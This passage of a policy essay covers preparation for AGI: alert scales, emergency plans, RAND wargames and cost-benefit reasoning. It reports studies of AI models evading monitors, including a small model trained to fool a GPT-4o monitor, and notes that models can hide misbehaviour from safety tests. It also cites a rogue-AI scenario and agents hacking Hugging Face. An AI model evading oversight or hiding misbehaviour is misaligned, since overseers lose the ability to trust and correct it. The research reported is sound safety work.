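The scientists declared level 3 on 5 June, level 4 on 7 June and level 5 on 9 June, and the largest eruption came on 15 June. They later estimated that the forecasts and evacuations saved at least 5,000 lives. The rules required a delay before anyone lowered the level, because a volcano can go quiet shortly before it erupts. An AI scale would need a similar rule, so that one disappointing model wouldn't cancel an alert.

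The levels described the volcano, and officials decided whom to evacuate. A scale like this avoids much of Sarma and colleagues' objection to automatic trip wires because scientists commit only to reporting their findings. It could also have shortened the argument over whether Anthropic had reached a doubling. On the illustrative scale, METR's November findings put the company at level 2 or 3, depending on whether METR's methods count as independent. Either level would have been a signal for governments to pay attention.

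But volcanologists had studied many eruptions elsewhere, so they could attach a time to each level. Nobody can yet say that AGI is possible "within two weeks" of a given speed-up. Volcanologists also own their instruments, whereas METR works with data that a company can redact. And Pinatubo went from its first explosions to its largest eruption in under 11 weeks, slightly less time than METR spent on its assessment of Anthropic. The most useful thing to copy may be the standing team with its equipment packed. For AI, that would mean trained evaluators who had already agreed on access with each company. No such body exists, since the UN panel has international standing but no right to company data, and METR, which has seen the data, has no official authority to issue an alert.

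### Checking a flood of results

If AI produces research faster than people can check it, scientists will have to decide what to check first. Mathematicians can begin with papers that come with Lean code, as about 325 of OpenAI's 722 manuscripts did. If a specialist needed two hours per paper to confirm that the code states the theorem claimed in the paper, checking all 325 would take 650 hours, or about four months of full-time work for one person. Referees could then rank the remaining papers by how many other results depend on them and how much harm an error would do. Journals could adopt such a rule now.

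In fields that analyse data, AI could rerun an author's code before an editor looks for a referee. This would catch mistakes in the calculation but not faulty data, and authors would have to supply their data and code.

Experiments are much harder to repeat. Between 2013 and 2021, the Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology tried to repeat 193 experiments from 53 prominent papers but completed only 50. No paper described an experiment fully enough for the team to repeat it without more information, and some authors did not help. AI could write fuller protocols, but somebody would still have to do the lab work, such as growing cells.

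Laboratories can make better use of limited capacity if they know which hypotheses are most likely to be right. Suppose AI proposes 10,000 hypotheses, of which 1% are true, and laboratories can test 500 a year. Testing 500 at random would confirm about five. If the AI ranked the hypotheses and 10% of its top 500 were true, testing those would confirm about 50, as many as random testing would with ten times the capacity. To check whether the ranking helps this much, laboratories could reserve 50 of the 500 tests for hypotheses picked at random and compare the success rates.

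### Safety research that cannot wait

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, argue that leaving difficult safety problems until AI can help solve them won't always work, because some problems will arrive before AI is capable enough to help and some opportunities to prevent harm will close early. Chan and colleagues add that AI may speed up safety research less than other AI research, because safety is harder to measure. For example, a model that hides its misbehaviour can make a safety method look successful.

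The most urgent work is therefore to find ways to tell whether an AI's safety research can be trusted, since researchers can't settle that by asking the same AI. METR studies one part of this problem by giving a model a secret task and having another model monitor it. In its 2025 tests, monitors that could read the model's written reasoning were highly effective, largely because the model nearly always wrote down its plan for evading them. But a small model learned to fool a monitor based on the much larger GPT-4o after being trained against it. Models with longer time horizons were better both at monitoring and at evading monitors, so researchers will have to repeat such experiments with each new generation of models.

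Even very capable AI could not remove some delays. Suppose a safety project takes two years, and a fifth of that time is spent waiting for people to take part, equipment to arrive or long experiments to finish. If AI did everything else ten times as fast, the project would still take 6.7 months, longer than the 26 weeks in the earlier example. Studies of how people supervise AI over long periods, and the training of evaluators, probably involve such delays. Work that a computer can check, such as finding faults in monitoring software, is a better candidate to postpone.

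### When a scientist should speak

Scientists who see a sign of danger have to decide whether to warn the public before they are sure. The decision depends on the stakes as well as the odds. If a justified warning would do B worth of good and a false one would do C worth of harm, speaking is worthwhile when the chance of being right exceeds

C ÷ (B + C).

If B is 20 times C, a chance of about 5% is enough. C is smaller when the scientist asks only for an investigation, so weak evidence can justify asking for one.

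False alarms also make people less likely to respond next time. In a 2009 study, the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas with more false alarms. About three in four American tornado warnings were false alarms at the time, yet forecasters kept issuing warnings because they would otherwise have missed more tornadoes. False reassurance also carries risks for scientists. In 2012 an Italian court convicted six scientists and an official of manslaughter over reassurances given before the 2009 L'Aquila earthquake, though an appeal court later cleared the scientists.

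Scientists can protect their credibility by stating what they know and how they could be wrong. Cotra did this the day after METR published its assessment of Anthropic. She warned that a simple extrapolation implied superintelligence within a year, but only if the acceleration compounded. She also said she had not seen the unredacted report. Even a careful warning like this can cause false alarm if readers repeat the forecast without the condition about compounding.

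It also helps to separate a panel's findings from its members' own advice. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026) explains that the panel's brief neither predicts a severe loss of control nor treats the uncertainty as evidence of safety. Two days later, in *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*, Bengio called uncontrolled AI an "unprecedented threat". Both statements can be reasonable, but if listeners mistake the speech for the panel's findings, a government that dislikes Bengio's advice has an excuse to dismiss the panel's evidence.

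Industry funding gives people another reason to doubt benchmark results. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath's development and had access to most of its problems and solutions. Sarma and colleagues report that the mathematicians who contributed problems did not know this until the day OpenAI announced its o3 model's results. The access made o3's score less credible to outsiders, though it doesn't prove that OpenAI trained on the problems. Disclosing the arrangement at the start would have let the mathematicians consider it when deciding whether to take part.

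Evaluators need companies to give them access to the models they test, but they can get their funding elsewhere, as METR did for its assessment of Anthropic. Governments and philanthropists have interests of their own, so Sarma and colleagues recommend spreading the work across universities, civil society, governments and international partnerships. An evaluator with several funders can publish a warning that one of them dislikes without risking its whole budget.

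## What governments and other institutions would need to prepare

Suppose a government receives credible news that a company in its country has AGI. Officials would have days to find out whether the news is true, settle who is in charge, talk to the company and learn what the law lets them do. Within weeks they would also have to deal with the public, other governments and any damage. They could hire few people and pass few laws in that time, so they would have to rely mostly on what they already had.

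### Checking the claim

RAND has rehearsed weeks like this in its "Day After AGI" exercises. Girven, who helps run them, counts 52 two-hour sessions in about a year, each using one of nine scenarios, and more than 1,400 player hours, which works out to about 13 players per session. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now puts the number of sessions in the hundreds. Players typically act as the American president's senior security advisers. They discuss a crisis and then learn how it has developed, usually for the worse.

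*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six sessions of a scenario in which players first heard that China would spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. They then learned that a leading American company believed it already had AGI and wanted the government's support.

The players had to judge whether the company was right with no way to check its claim, and they wanted the government to have the expertise to find out. Their advice also depended on how much time they thought they had, which depended on how they defined AGI. Given the same facts, players who expected a lasting advantage for whoever got AGI first wanted aggressive action that would bypass normal procedures, while those more worried about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead in return for an understanding with China.

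METR took eleven weeks to assess Anthropic, which is too long for a government to wait before making its first decision. Testers could probably give a rough answer within days if they already had access to the company's models, a set of tasks and an agreed definition of AGI. *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a statement to Parliament by the minister for AI, reports that Britain's AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical specialists (Narayan, 2026). They could do little to help in the first week if they had to begin by negotiating access.

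Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *AI Emergency Preparedness*, suggest how the American government could hear such news earlier. It could:

- interview researchers at the three to five leading developers, perhaps monthly, about their models' most worrying abilities and how much AI speeds up their work;
- place auditors inside the companies, like the resident inspectors at nuclear power plants;
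- run a hotline staffed by people trained to recognise an AI emergency;
- monitor public sources such as forums, and look for unusually rapid purchases of AI hardware;
- set up an office to forecast dangerous abilities, write emergency plans and alert the president's advisers.

Interviews would be the easiest to start. Before METR published its assessment, they might have revealed how much Anthropic's staff thought AI was speeding up their work. But programmers have badly misjudged how much AI helps them, so interviews would be more reliable for deciding what to investigate than for measuring how fast research was going.

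A warning also has to reach someone with authority. Wasil and colleagues worry that a junior official might not know whom to tell, or that a senior one might not see why AI that does AI research is a security problem. If detection, escalation and response each had an independent 80% chance of working, all three would work only about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 51%). Even perfect detection would raise that only to 64%.

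Wasil and colleagues' main scenario is a useful comparison for 2026. Before the emergency begins, AI already makes a company's research two or three times as fast. The emergency starts when a successor makes research about ten times as fast, and within days or months this system is far more intelligent than the best human scientists. METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, which is close to the scenario's conditions before the emergency. Wasil and colleagues also counted on a 2023 executive order that required developers to share their safety test results with the government, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

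### Taking charge

In the United States, the obvious group to handle the news is the Super Intelligence Force, which Trump created in the autumn of 2026. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it, and its members include the vice-president and the treasury secretary (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*), so they can reach the president quickly.

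But the group's job is to give advice. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the group adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days to answer questions about the government's role, which would give it until mid-February 2027. It has asked the president's science advisers to assess risks in cybersecurity and infrastructure, biosecurity, and the control of models. If the news came in January, the group might have to lead a response before deciding what to recommend.

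Wasil and colleagues say that in the first 48 hours after officials detect AI research accelerating out of control, the government should halt development of the system, secure the model's weights, and bring AI and security experts together. Officials could arrange the meeting in a day, but building strong protection for the weights against a foreign intelligence service takes far longer than two days. In an emergency, a company could disconnect the computers that hold the model and restrict access to them, but neither step would help if thieves already had a copy.

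Halting development requires either the company's consent or a legal order. An American president can declare a national emergency, which makes powers in many laws available, but few of them fit this case. The main law on economic emergencies requires a threat that comes largely from abroad, so it would fit a foreign state stealing a model better than a company building AGI in California. Courts can also overrule the president. In April 1952 Harry Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and eight weeks later the Supreme Court ruled that he had no power to seize them.

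British ministers have broader powers. Under the Civil Contingencies Act of 2004 they can make emergency regulations, which lapse after seven days unless Parliament approves them. No government has used this power, even during the Covid-19 pandemic. Instead, Parliament passed the Coronavirus Act in March 2020, within six days of its introduction. It acted this quickly partly because officials had already drafted a bill for an influenza pandemic. A government could draft a bill for an AI emergency now without asking Parliament to pass it.

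Some people want emergency powers written into law beforehand. *Trump's Super Intelligence Force should build a last-resort defense* (Wasinger and Yang, 2026) proposes an "emergency brake" for threats to human survival. If independent experts verified that a threat was imminent and no safer option remained, the government could order data centres to shut down. Operators would have to be able to stop their systems themselves, because backup generators could keep data centres running after grid power was cut. Courts and Congress would review each order afterwards, and it would expire automatically.

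The proposal deals sensibly with the risk of abuse, but its high standard of proof would limit its use. Experts with access to Anthropic's private data could not agree on whether its research had doubled in speed, so they would probably struggle to verify a threat to human survival within hours. A government would also need lesser powers that require less evidence, such as sending in evaluators or requiring a company to preserve its records.

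### When nobody knows who is attacking

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four sessions of another, more severe RAND scenario. The scenario begins with a huge cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and power and water systems. The attack kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later, investigators trace it to uncontrolled AI agents that have spread around the world and begun taking over factories.

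The players' preferred response depended on whom they blamed. If China had launched the attack, they considered it an act of war and wanted to prevent further Chinese action, for example near Taiwan. If an AI was acting on its own, they needed China's help to lock down networks before it spread further. A government could hardly prepare to fight China while asking for its close cooperation.

| What players wanted to do | What stopped them |
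|---|---|
| Identify the attacker | No quick way to trace an AI agent to its owner, or to tell an accident from an attack |
| Shut down the most dangerous machines | No list of which were most vulnerable, and no arrangements with the companies that make and run them |
| Coordinate with companies and allies | Ordinary communications might be compromised |
| Work with China | No existing channel for discussing a rogue AI |
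| Attack the AI | No known method, though ideas ranged from isolating a data centre to electromagnetic weapons |
| Tell the public what to do | No agreement on what civilians should do |

Some players thought that citizens might have to destroy dangerous machines themselves. Others replied that vigilantes could wreck equipment needed for the recovery. A government that had not decided before the attack whether citizens should destroy machines would probably give conflicting instructions.

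These results are better evidence of what officials lack than of what would work, because participants could ask for any capability without showing that anyone could build it. Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former government officials or staff, and the rest were analysts. Smith and colleagues plan to give players some of these capabilities in later sessions, which would better test whether the capabilities help.

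A game's designers also influence its lessons. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) concluded from 43 sessions of a different exercise, *Intelligence Rising*, that races between AI developers are destabilising and that international cooperation is crucial. Their agreement with RAND's players is encouraging, but it may partly reflect the similar worries that people who build games about AI crises tend to have.

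*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a separate RAND study, examined the same kind of emergency without using a game. It found that governments and companies had no shared view of which signs should worry them and no clear threshold for declaring an emergency. The study recommends a common definition of loss of control, mandatory incident reporting, tracking of computing resources, and regular drills at AI companies. It also warns that ordinary cybersecurity tools may not contain a capable AI, and that containment could fail if the AI gained control of enough resources before anyone noticed.

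Prevention has received much more attention than what to do after it fails. Gruetzemacher (2026) proposes a framework for responding to such a failure, with one part on containing and neutralising the AI and another on making infrastructure and institutions able to survive it. The second part is useful even if nobody finds a good way to contain or neutralise the AI, and it would also help against human attackers.

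### Plans compared

By December 2026, several governments had partial plans for an AI emergency, but none of the plans below covers every step from verification to recovery.

| Plan | Status | What it offers | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| American Super Intelligence Force | At work since October 2026 | Senior leadership and advice on the government's role | A settled response before its work ends in early 2027 |
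| British measures | Announced in October 2026 | A specialist capability for major incidents involving AI agents, and AI for cyber defence | A response to AGI that arrives without an incident |
| China's emergency plan | Adopted in February 2025 | AI security listed with earthquakes and cyberattacks as a possible disaster | A way to slow or check AI research, as far as its published outline shows |
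| European AGI Preparedness Report | Proposed in December 2025 | An agenda for the whole European Union within six months | Powers or staff for an emergency |
| Wasinger and Yang's emergency brake | Proposed in 2026 | Legal and technical means to shut down data centres | Legislation, equipment and an agreed test |

Narayan describes the British capability as a response to serious incidents in which AI agents "behave unexpectedly or act beyond their instructions". An AGI that did exactly what its owners wanted might not count as such an incident, although it could still disrupt the labour market or give one company enormous power. The government has also considered wider changes. *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (Aldane, 2026) reports that the government's science office published five possible futures in July for departments to test their policies against.

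China added AI to its existing emergency system, which is quicker than building a new one. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) explains that Chinese law divides emergency work into four phases, which are preventing and preparing for disasters, watching for signs of them, responding, and rebuilding. Local officials already use these phases for floods and epidemics. An article in The Strategist, an Australian security publication, calls China the first country to prepare explicitly for AI incidents at national level, and urges Australia to add AI to its own crisis framework. However, a system built for floods relies on officials being able to see the disaster, and AGI might first appear on a company's private servers, where they cannot see it.

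The European proposal covers a longer period. *Europe and the geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) calls on the president of the European Commission to request an independent report on how Europe can gain from AGI while remaining sovereign, how its institutions and societies can prepare for rapid change, and how it can strengthen international stability. The report's lead author would need technical credibility and "the highest political standing", and would present it to the heads of government.

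A prominent author could get 27 governments to discuss AGI at the same time, which few experts could do alone. But if the Commission asked for the report in January 2027, it would arrive in July, and governments would still have to agree on laws and budgets. Lifland and colleagues expect AI to surpass the best human AI researchers before the end of 2027. Negele and colleagues consider AGI plausible between 2030 and 2040 or earlier, and the report makes more sense on their timeline.

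Chatham House, a foreign policy institute in London, has argued for the narrower step of preparing protocols for an AI crisis in advance. Such a protocol could specify which people in each government may call one another, what they must share within the first day, and how they will check a claim. Officials could write it in weeks, without agreeing on when AGI will arrive or what Europe should do about it. The two ideas complement each other, but the protocol should come first because it would be useful sooner.

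### How well readiness on paper predicted the pandemic

All these plans could be in place and still fail. The best recent test of official readiness came from the Global Health Security Index, which scored 195 countries on their ability to prevent, detect and respond to epidemics. It appeared in October 2019, about two months before doctors in Wuhan noticed the first cases of COVID-19. The United States ranked first, scoring 83.5 out of 100, and Britain ranked second.

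More than a million Americans died of COVID-19. New Zealand, which ranked 35th, had fewer deaths from all causes than normal in the first two years of the pandemic. Being a remote island country helped, but its government also closed the border early and used the time this gained.

Early studies found that the index predicted outcomes badly. In 2020 Enoch Abbey and colleagues found no useful relationship among rich countries, and other researchers found that countries with higher scores had more deaths. Part of the reason was that countries with low scores often had young populations, which the virus harmed less, and failed to record many deaths. In 2023 Jorge Ledesma and colleagues corrected for both problems and found that countries with higher scores tended to have fewer excess deaths. Some of these researchers had worked on the index, but their corrections were reasonable.

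So preparation probably helped, though a high score did not guarantee that a government would use its preparations. A 2022 *Lancet* study of 177 countries found that trust in government and trust among citizens were more closely associated with low infection rates than preparedness scores were. People who distrust a government may ignore its instructions, however good its plan is. The same could happen in an AI emergency, especially if officials had spent the previous year saying there was nothing to worry about.

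Rehearsals didn't guarantee readiness either. Between January and August 2019, American officials practised responding to a hypothetical influenza pandemic that began in China, and found confusion about which agency was in charge. Some of the same confusion returned a few months later in the COVID-19 pandemic. Players in RAND's exercises have identified many gaps in preparation for AGI, and the lesson of 2019 is that somebody must have the money and authority to close them.

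Governments can also rehearse for the wrong event. Britain's official Covid-19 inquiry concluded in 2024 that the country had "prepared for the wrong pandemic", because its plans were for influenza. At a meeting described by the Brown Pandemic Center, American business leaders preferred checklists and decision trees to a separate playbook for every scenario. Players in RAND's exercises asked for playbooks, but a checklist for verifying a claim, protecting a model and contacting other states would be useful in most of RAND's scenarios.

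Timing each step in an unannounced drill would measure readiness better than a list of plans would. Officials could record how many hours they needed to reach a company's head of security at night, give a tester access to a model, and obtain a legal order. Wasil and colleagues recommend regular drills of this kind. The first results would be embarrassing, but they would show whether officials could complete the steps within the lead time.

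### What can wait for AI's help

A government can't prepare for everything, and AGI itself might help with much of the work. MacAskill and Moorhouse, of Forethought, consider how far governments can rely on that help. They imagine a century of technological progress squeezed into a decade. If events also moved ten times as fast, a thirteen-day crisis like the Cuban missile crisis would be over in about 31 hours. People could not deliberate fast enough to keep pace unless AI improved their institutions too.

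They accept that many problems can wait, because a future AI could solve them better and more cheaply. As with safety research, the exceptions are problems that will arrive before trustworthy AI can help, and opportunities that will close before then. For example, companies and countries may agree to share the gains from AGI while none of them knows who will win, but the winner would have little reason to agree afterwards.

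Applied to the preparations that a government might consider, this reasoning gives roughly the following answers.

| Preparation | Can it wait? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Protecting models from theft | No | Nobody can recall a stolen model |
| Limits on who may control AGI | No | Whoever gains power from it could block the limits |
| Agreements to share its benefits | No | They are easier to reach before anyone has won |
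| Emergency laws | No | AI can draft a law quickly, but legislators still have to agree |
| Vaccines and software repairs for new threats | Partly | AI can speed up design, but factories and tests must be ready |
| Detailed rules for an economy after AGI | Mostly | AI could help, and there will be better evidence |

The argument depends on AI being able to give trustworthy policy advice well before it can do dangerous research. If that happened, fewer preparations would be urgent. Governments can encourage this order by using AI for forecasting, analysis and drafting now, so that officials know its weaknesses before an emergency. But the most capable AI adviser might belong to a company the government is investigating, so officials would need access to models from more than one developer and some computers of their own to run them on.

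### Protecting computers and health

If officials fail to contain the emergency, the country has to absorb the damage. Jackson (2026) argues in the RAND paper *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* that AI's value to a country depends on how much remains after accidents, misuse and wider disruption. Protecting against these harms would therefore be part of competing in AI, and not just a burden on it.

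Computer failures can spread fast. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals and banks. The company withdrew the update within about 80 minutes, which an AI trying to cause damage would not do, and staff still had to repair many of the machines by hand. RAND's players wanted backup systems for finance, food and health care, and at least one group wanted a secure means of communication in case the ordinary networks failed.

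Defenders can also use AI to find and repair faults before attackers exploit them, and the British measures include frontier AI for the government's cyber defences. Repairing faults is often harder than finding them. A hospital may be unable to update a scanner without the manufacturer's approval, and a water company may have few engineers who know its control system. A government that found a thousand faults in a week would also need people to repair them, starting with those that could do the most harm.

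Biological defence has a longer delay between a warning and a useful response. Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario*, ran ten exercises with 119 participants in which someone accidentally released a virus designed by AI. The participants' highest priority was better surveillance for new diseases. If infections doubled every three days, detecting an outbreak three weeks (seven doublings) earlier would allow a response when there were 1/128 as many infections.

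Suppliers of synthetic DNA can screen orders for dangerous sequences, but AI can help people design sequences that don't resemble known threats. In 2025, researchers led by a team at Microsoft reported that AI-redesigned toxins had evaded suppliers' screening software. After an update, the software caught about 97% of the versions most likely to work, though a determined attacker could keep trying. Cleaner indoor air and stockpiles of protective masks would help against a virus that screening missed.

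### Keeping payments and incomes going

If card payments fail, people need another way to buy food. In 2025 the Dutch central bank advised people to keep €70 in cash for each adult and €30 for each child, enough for about three days. Sweden sends every household a booklet on how to manage for a week without normal services. Neither measure requires anyone to believe in AGI. They would allow time for repairs and reduce the chance of panic, although cash is of little use if shops can't open their tills.

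Lost income could remain a problem for longer than lost services. The pandemic showed that governments can pay people quickly when they already have the right records. Britain's furlough scheme, which paid most of the wages of staff who could not work, was announced on 20 March 2020 and opened for claims one month later. Employers already sent regular payroll data to the tax authority. The scheme for self-employed people did not open until mid-May. In the United States, Congress added a flat $600 a week to unemployment benefits, partly because many states' old computer systems could not easily calculate a share of each person's former wage.

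These schemes assumed that people would return to their jobs. Regular unemployment benefits in most American states last no more than 26 weeks, but a worker replaced by AGI might never get the same kind of work again. If machines replaced workers on a large scale, the American government could also lose revenue just as more people needed support, unless it could tax the profits from AGI. Individual income and payroll taxes provide more than four-fifths of its revenue, and much of that comes from wages.

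Korinek has suggested starting with a small "seed" basic income that could grow if wages fell. Paying $20 a month to about 265 million American adults would cost about $64 billion a year. Paying them $1,000 a month would cost about $3.2 trillion a year, or roughly 60% of federal revenue in 2025. The small payment would give the government a tested list of recipients and a way to reach them, though it would be too little to live on. Building the list and testing it with a single payment would cost less. The government would still have to find the money for larger payments in an emergency.

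### Plans for firms, hospitals and universities

If a government ordered an AI developer to shut down its models, every customer would lose them on the same day, a danger that most emergency plans overlook. Even a justified order might interrupt medical services, payrolls and deliveries. Officials therefore need to know beforehand who depends on each model, and customers need to know how long they could manage without it.

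Most firms can start by listing the tasks that would stop if their main AI supplier disappeared. They can arrange a second supplier for some of those tasks and keep a few people in practice at doing the rest. A second supplier helps less if it runs in the same data centre or resells the same model. RAND's *Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit* identifies steps that businesses and civil society can take under existing law, so they need not wait for a national plan.

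AI developers have the most to plan for. According to Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout*, companies including OpenAI and Anthropic are preparing contingency plans and running runaway-AI scenarios. These plans would be more useful if the companies practised them with the government, since each side may be assuming that the other will decide when to shut a system down or tell the public.

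In 2017 the WannaCry attack disrupted at least 80 of England's 236 hospital trusts, although the attackers had not specifically targeted hospitals. Staff went back to pen and paper, and an estimated 19,000 appointments were cancelled. A hospital can practise working without computers by running a ward for several hours on a quiet day without its electronic records or AI tools. This drill will become more important as doctors who trained with AI replace those who learned to work without it.

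Universities could lend governments experts, since many of the people who understand advanced AI and don't work for a developer are academics. In the week after the news, every ministry would be calling the same few people. A university could agree now on which staff it would release, who would pay them and who would teach their classes. The experts could also get security clearances in advance, since these can take months and would otherwise use up most of the warning time.

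## How much preparation is worth its cost

All these preparations use money or skilled people that a government could use elsewhere, and AGI may come late, gradually or never. The usual argument for preparing anyway is that money wasted by preparing too early is a smaller loss than the irreversible harm that may follow from preparing too late. Sarma and colleagues point out that the early spending wouldn't all be wasted. A country that hired AI experts and learned to test models in the 2020s would still have a use for both if AGI came in 2050.

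### The argument from unequal costs

Suppose a measure costs C and has a probability q of preventing a loss L if AGI arrives suddenly. If the chance of a sudden arrival is p, the measure pays when

p × q × L > C.

Take a $1 billion programme that would have a 2% chance of preventing $500 billion of damage.

| Chance of sudden arrival | Expected saving | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | $0.2 billion | The programme costs five times what it saves |
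| 10% | $1 billion | It breaks even |
| 30% | $3 billion | It saves three times what it costs |

Two ministers could agree on everything the programme would do and still disagree about whether to fund it, because one thinks a sudden arrival of AGI is unlikely.

Many measures also do some good if AGI never comes. If the same programme prevented $900 million in damage from ordinary cyberattacks, preparing for AGI would have to justify only the remaining $100 million of its cost, and the programme would be worth funding at any p above 1%. If it prevented more than $1 billion in damage, it would be a no-regret measure, and the ministers could fund it without agreeing on p.

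In a lecture in November 2026, Paul Christiano declined to estimate the chance of catastrophe, saying that people needed to be prepared whether it was 5%, 50% or 90%. Henry (2026), in *Whatever the Odds*, agrees but adds that the odds should determine how much to spend. The formula supports this, since a measure aimed only at a sudden arrival can cost 18 times as much at 90% as at 5% and still be worth its cost.

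The argument becomes unreliable when L is extremely large. American agencies typically value preventing one death at more than $10 million, so the deaths of eight billion people would be a loss of at least $80 quadrillion. If p were 5%, a measure with a one-in-a-million chance of preventing that loss would be worth $4 billion. But nobody can tell a one-in-a-million chance from a one-in-a-billion chance, and at one in a billion the measure would be worth $4 million. The measure might even increase the danger, for example by driving research into secret projects. Sarma and colleagues warn that people can defend almost any spending this way. Extinction would still be an enormous loss, so it makes sense to scrutinize q. Supporters of a measure should be able to explain how it would work and why the same money wouldn't reduce the risk more elsewhere.

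### The costs of preparing too much

Some drawbacks of preparing are easy to overlook. Sarma and colleagues mention that rules can lead people to abandon research, a loss nobody can count, and that restrictions can stop defenders from using AI. Rules can also protect large companies from competition. A $5 million compliance bill is half the annual revenue for a start-up earning $10 million, but only 0.05% for a company earning $10 billion. After Europe's data protection law took effect in 2018, websites dropped many of their smaller technology suppliers, and Google and Facebook gained market share. Most of that effect faded within the year, though it lasted in advertising.

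Emergency powers can outlast the emergency. France declared a state of emergency for 12 days after the Paris attacks of November 2015. In the first weeks, officials used it to put climate activists under house arrest. Parliament extended it six times, and when it ended after almost two years, a new law made some of the powers permanent.

A government that prepares for something that doesn't happen can also lose credibility. In 1976, after a soldier died of swine flu in New Jersey, President Ford announced a plan to vaccinate every American. More than 40 million people were vaccinated, but the pandemic never came, and officials stopped the programme when some recipients developed a rare form of paralysis. Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg, who reviewed the programme for the government, criticised officials for combining the decision to make the vaccine with the decision to use it. The government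 could have stockpiled the vaccine and waited to see whether the virus spread.

These costs are a strong argument against restrictions and standing powers adopted before anyone knows whether they are needed, but a weaker one against hiring experts or repairing software.

### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think planning around the arrival of AGI is a mistake. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they call AI "normal" in the way that electricity and the internet are, and they still expect it to transform society. According to a review in Jotwell, they divide this process into three stages: invention, such as a new language model; innovation, such as a legal research tool that uses the model; and diffusion, as law firms adopt the tool. An AI company can speed up invention, but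 diffusion depends on how fast other people and organisations change.

On one view, AGI is not a meaningful event, because a model reaching some level of ability has no immediate effect on the economy. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July talk to machine learning researchers, Narayanan (2026) argued that no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. In September he gave software as a precedent. AI now writes nearly all the code at many companies, but they still need engineers and release software only moderately faster. He expects people to keep doing the work between tasks, which is essential but hard to specify. Evidence from radiology also fits slow adoption. In May 2026 the journalist Derek Thompson noted that employment and wages were still rising for radiologists, whose jobs had recently seemed vulnerable.

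In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) conclude that resilience is the most neglected defence and "must become central". They expect very capable models to remain widely available, so they don't want to rely on making models safe or keeping them from attackers. They criticise people who treat slowing AI as the main protection and people who want to shield existing institutions from change. For example, they would look for ways to speed up clinical trials, which will hold up new treatments if AI makes drug discovery faster.

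Critics can cite recent progress in reply. In October 2026, mathematicians had hundreds of new results to check, whether or not they had adopted the model that produced them. OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, and this did not depend on the company having adopted them. Slow adoption therefore protects more against job losses than against attacks or a sudden surge of results. This is a reason to doubt that sudden shocks are unlikely, but it also strengthens the case for resilience.

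Another reply concerns research automation. Narayanan said in July that his framework would hold barring a discontinuity, such as one caused by recursive self-improvement. METR's finding about Anthropic makes that exception more relevant, although a doubled pace is not yet a discontinuity. Kapoor and colleagues, writing five days after METR, report that expert reviewers clearly rejected research papers written by leading AI agents. Both results could be right, since METR also found that AI did much better on tasks a computer could grade. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, thinks it would be wrong to dismiss people who expect superintelligence soon, partly because they include AI pioneers and people with impressive forecasting records.

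*Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* (Imagining the Digital Future, 2026) objects that "all other efforts at resilience are meaningless if humanity goes extinct", and calls for an international ban on more powerful AI. The claim about resilience is too strong, because some resilience makes extinction less likely. Detecting an engineered virus early could save most of the people it would otherwise kill. But better disease surveillance and backup power would probably do little against an AI that could outwit everyone who tried to stop it.

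### Irving's case for a pause

Geoffrey Irving was chief scientist of Britain's AI Security Institute and now holds the same post at Resolution, a nonprofit that studies how to keep superintelligence safe. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, an essay for TIME, Irving (2026) puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50%, though he does not claim the figure is precise. His main point is that several basic disputes about AI will probably stay unresolved until it is too late to change course, so he wants to pause AI development now.

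Irving gave more of his reasoning in a June interview with Reed (2026) for the 80,000 Hours Podcast. AI companies plan to train models to have good character, use models to help supervise models, and watch them closely. Irving thinks this could work, but all the evidence comes from models that are still below human level in important ways. At DeepMind, his team trained a model that mostly avoided racist statements when it answered factual questions, but when they then trained it to write poetry, it readily wrote racist poems. He fears a similar failure when models become more capable than the people supervising them. A company can try again if its new model turns out weak, but after a bad enough safety failure, there may be nobody left who can try again.

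Irving's figure of 50% is easy to challenge, since being unsure whether something will happen doesn't make its probability 50%. If extinction required three independent failures, each with a 50% chance, the risk would be 12.5%. The failures would probably not be independent, and there may be several routes to disaster, so the true risk could be higher than 12.5%. But Irving's argument doesn't need a figure as high as 50%. In the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, between 38% and 51% of the researchers, depending on the question's wording, gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction.

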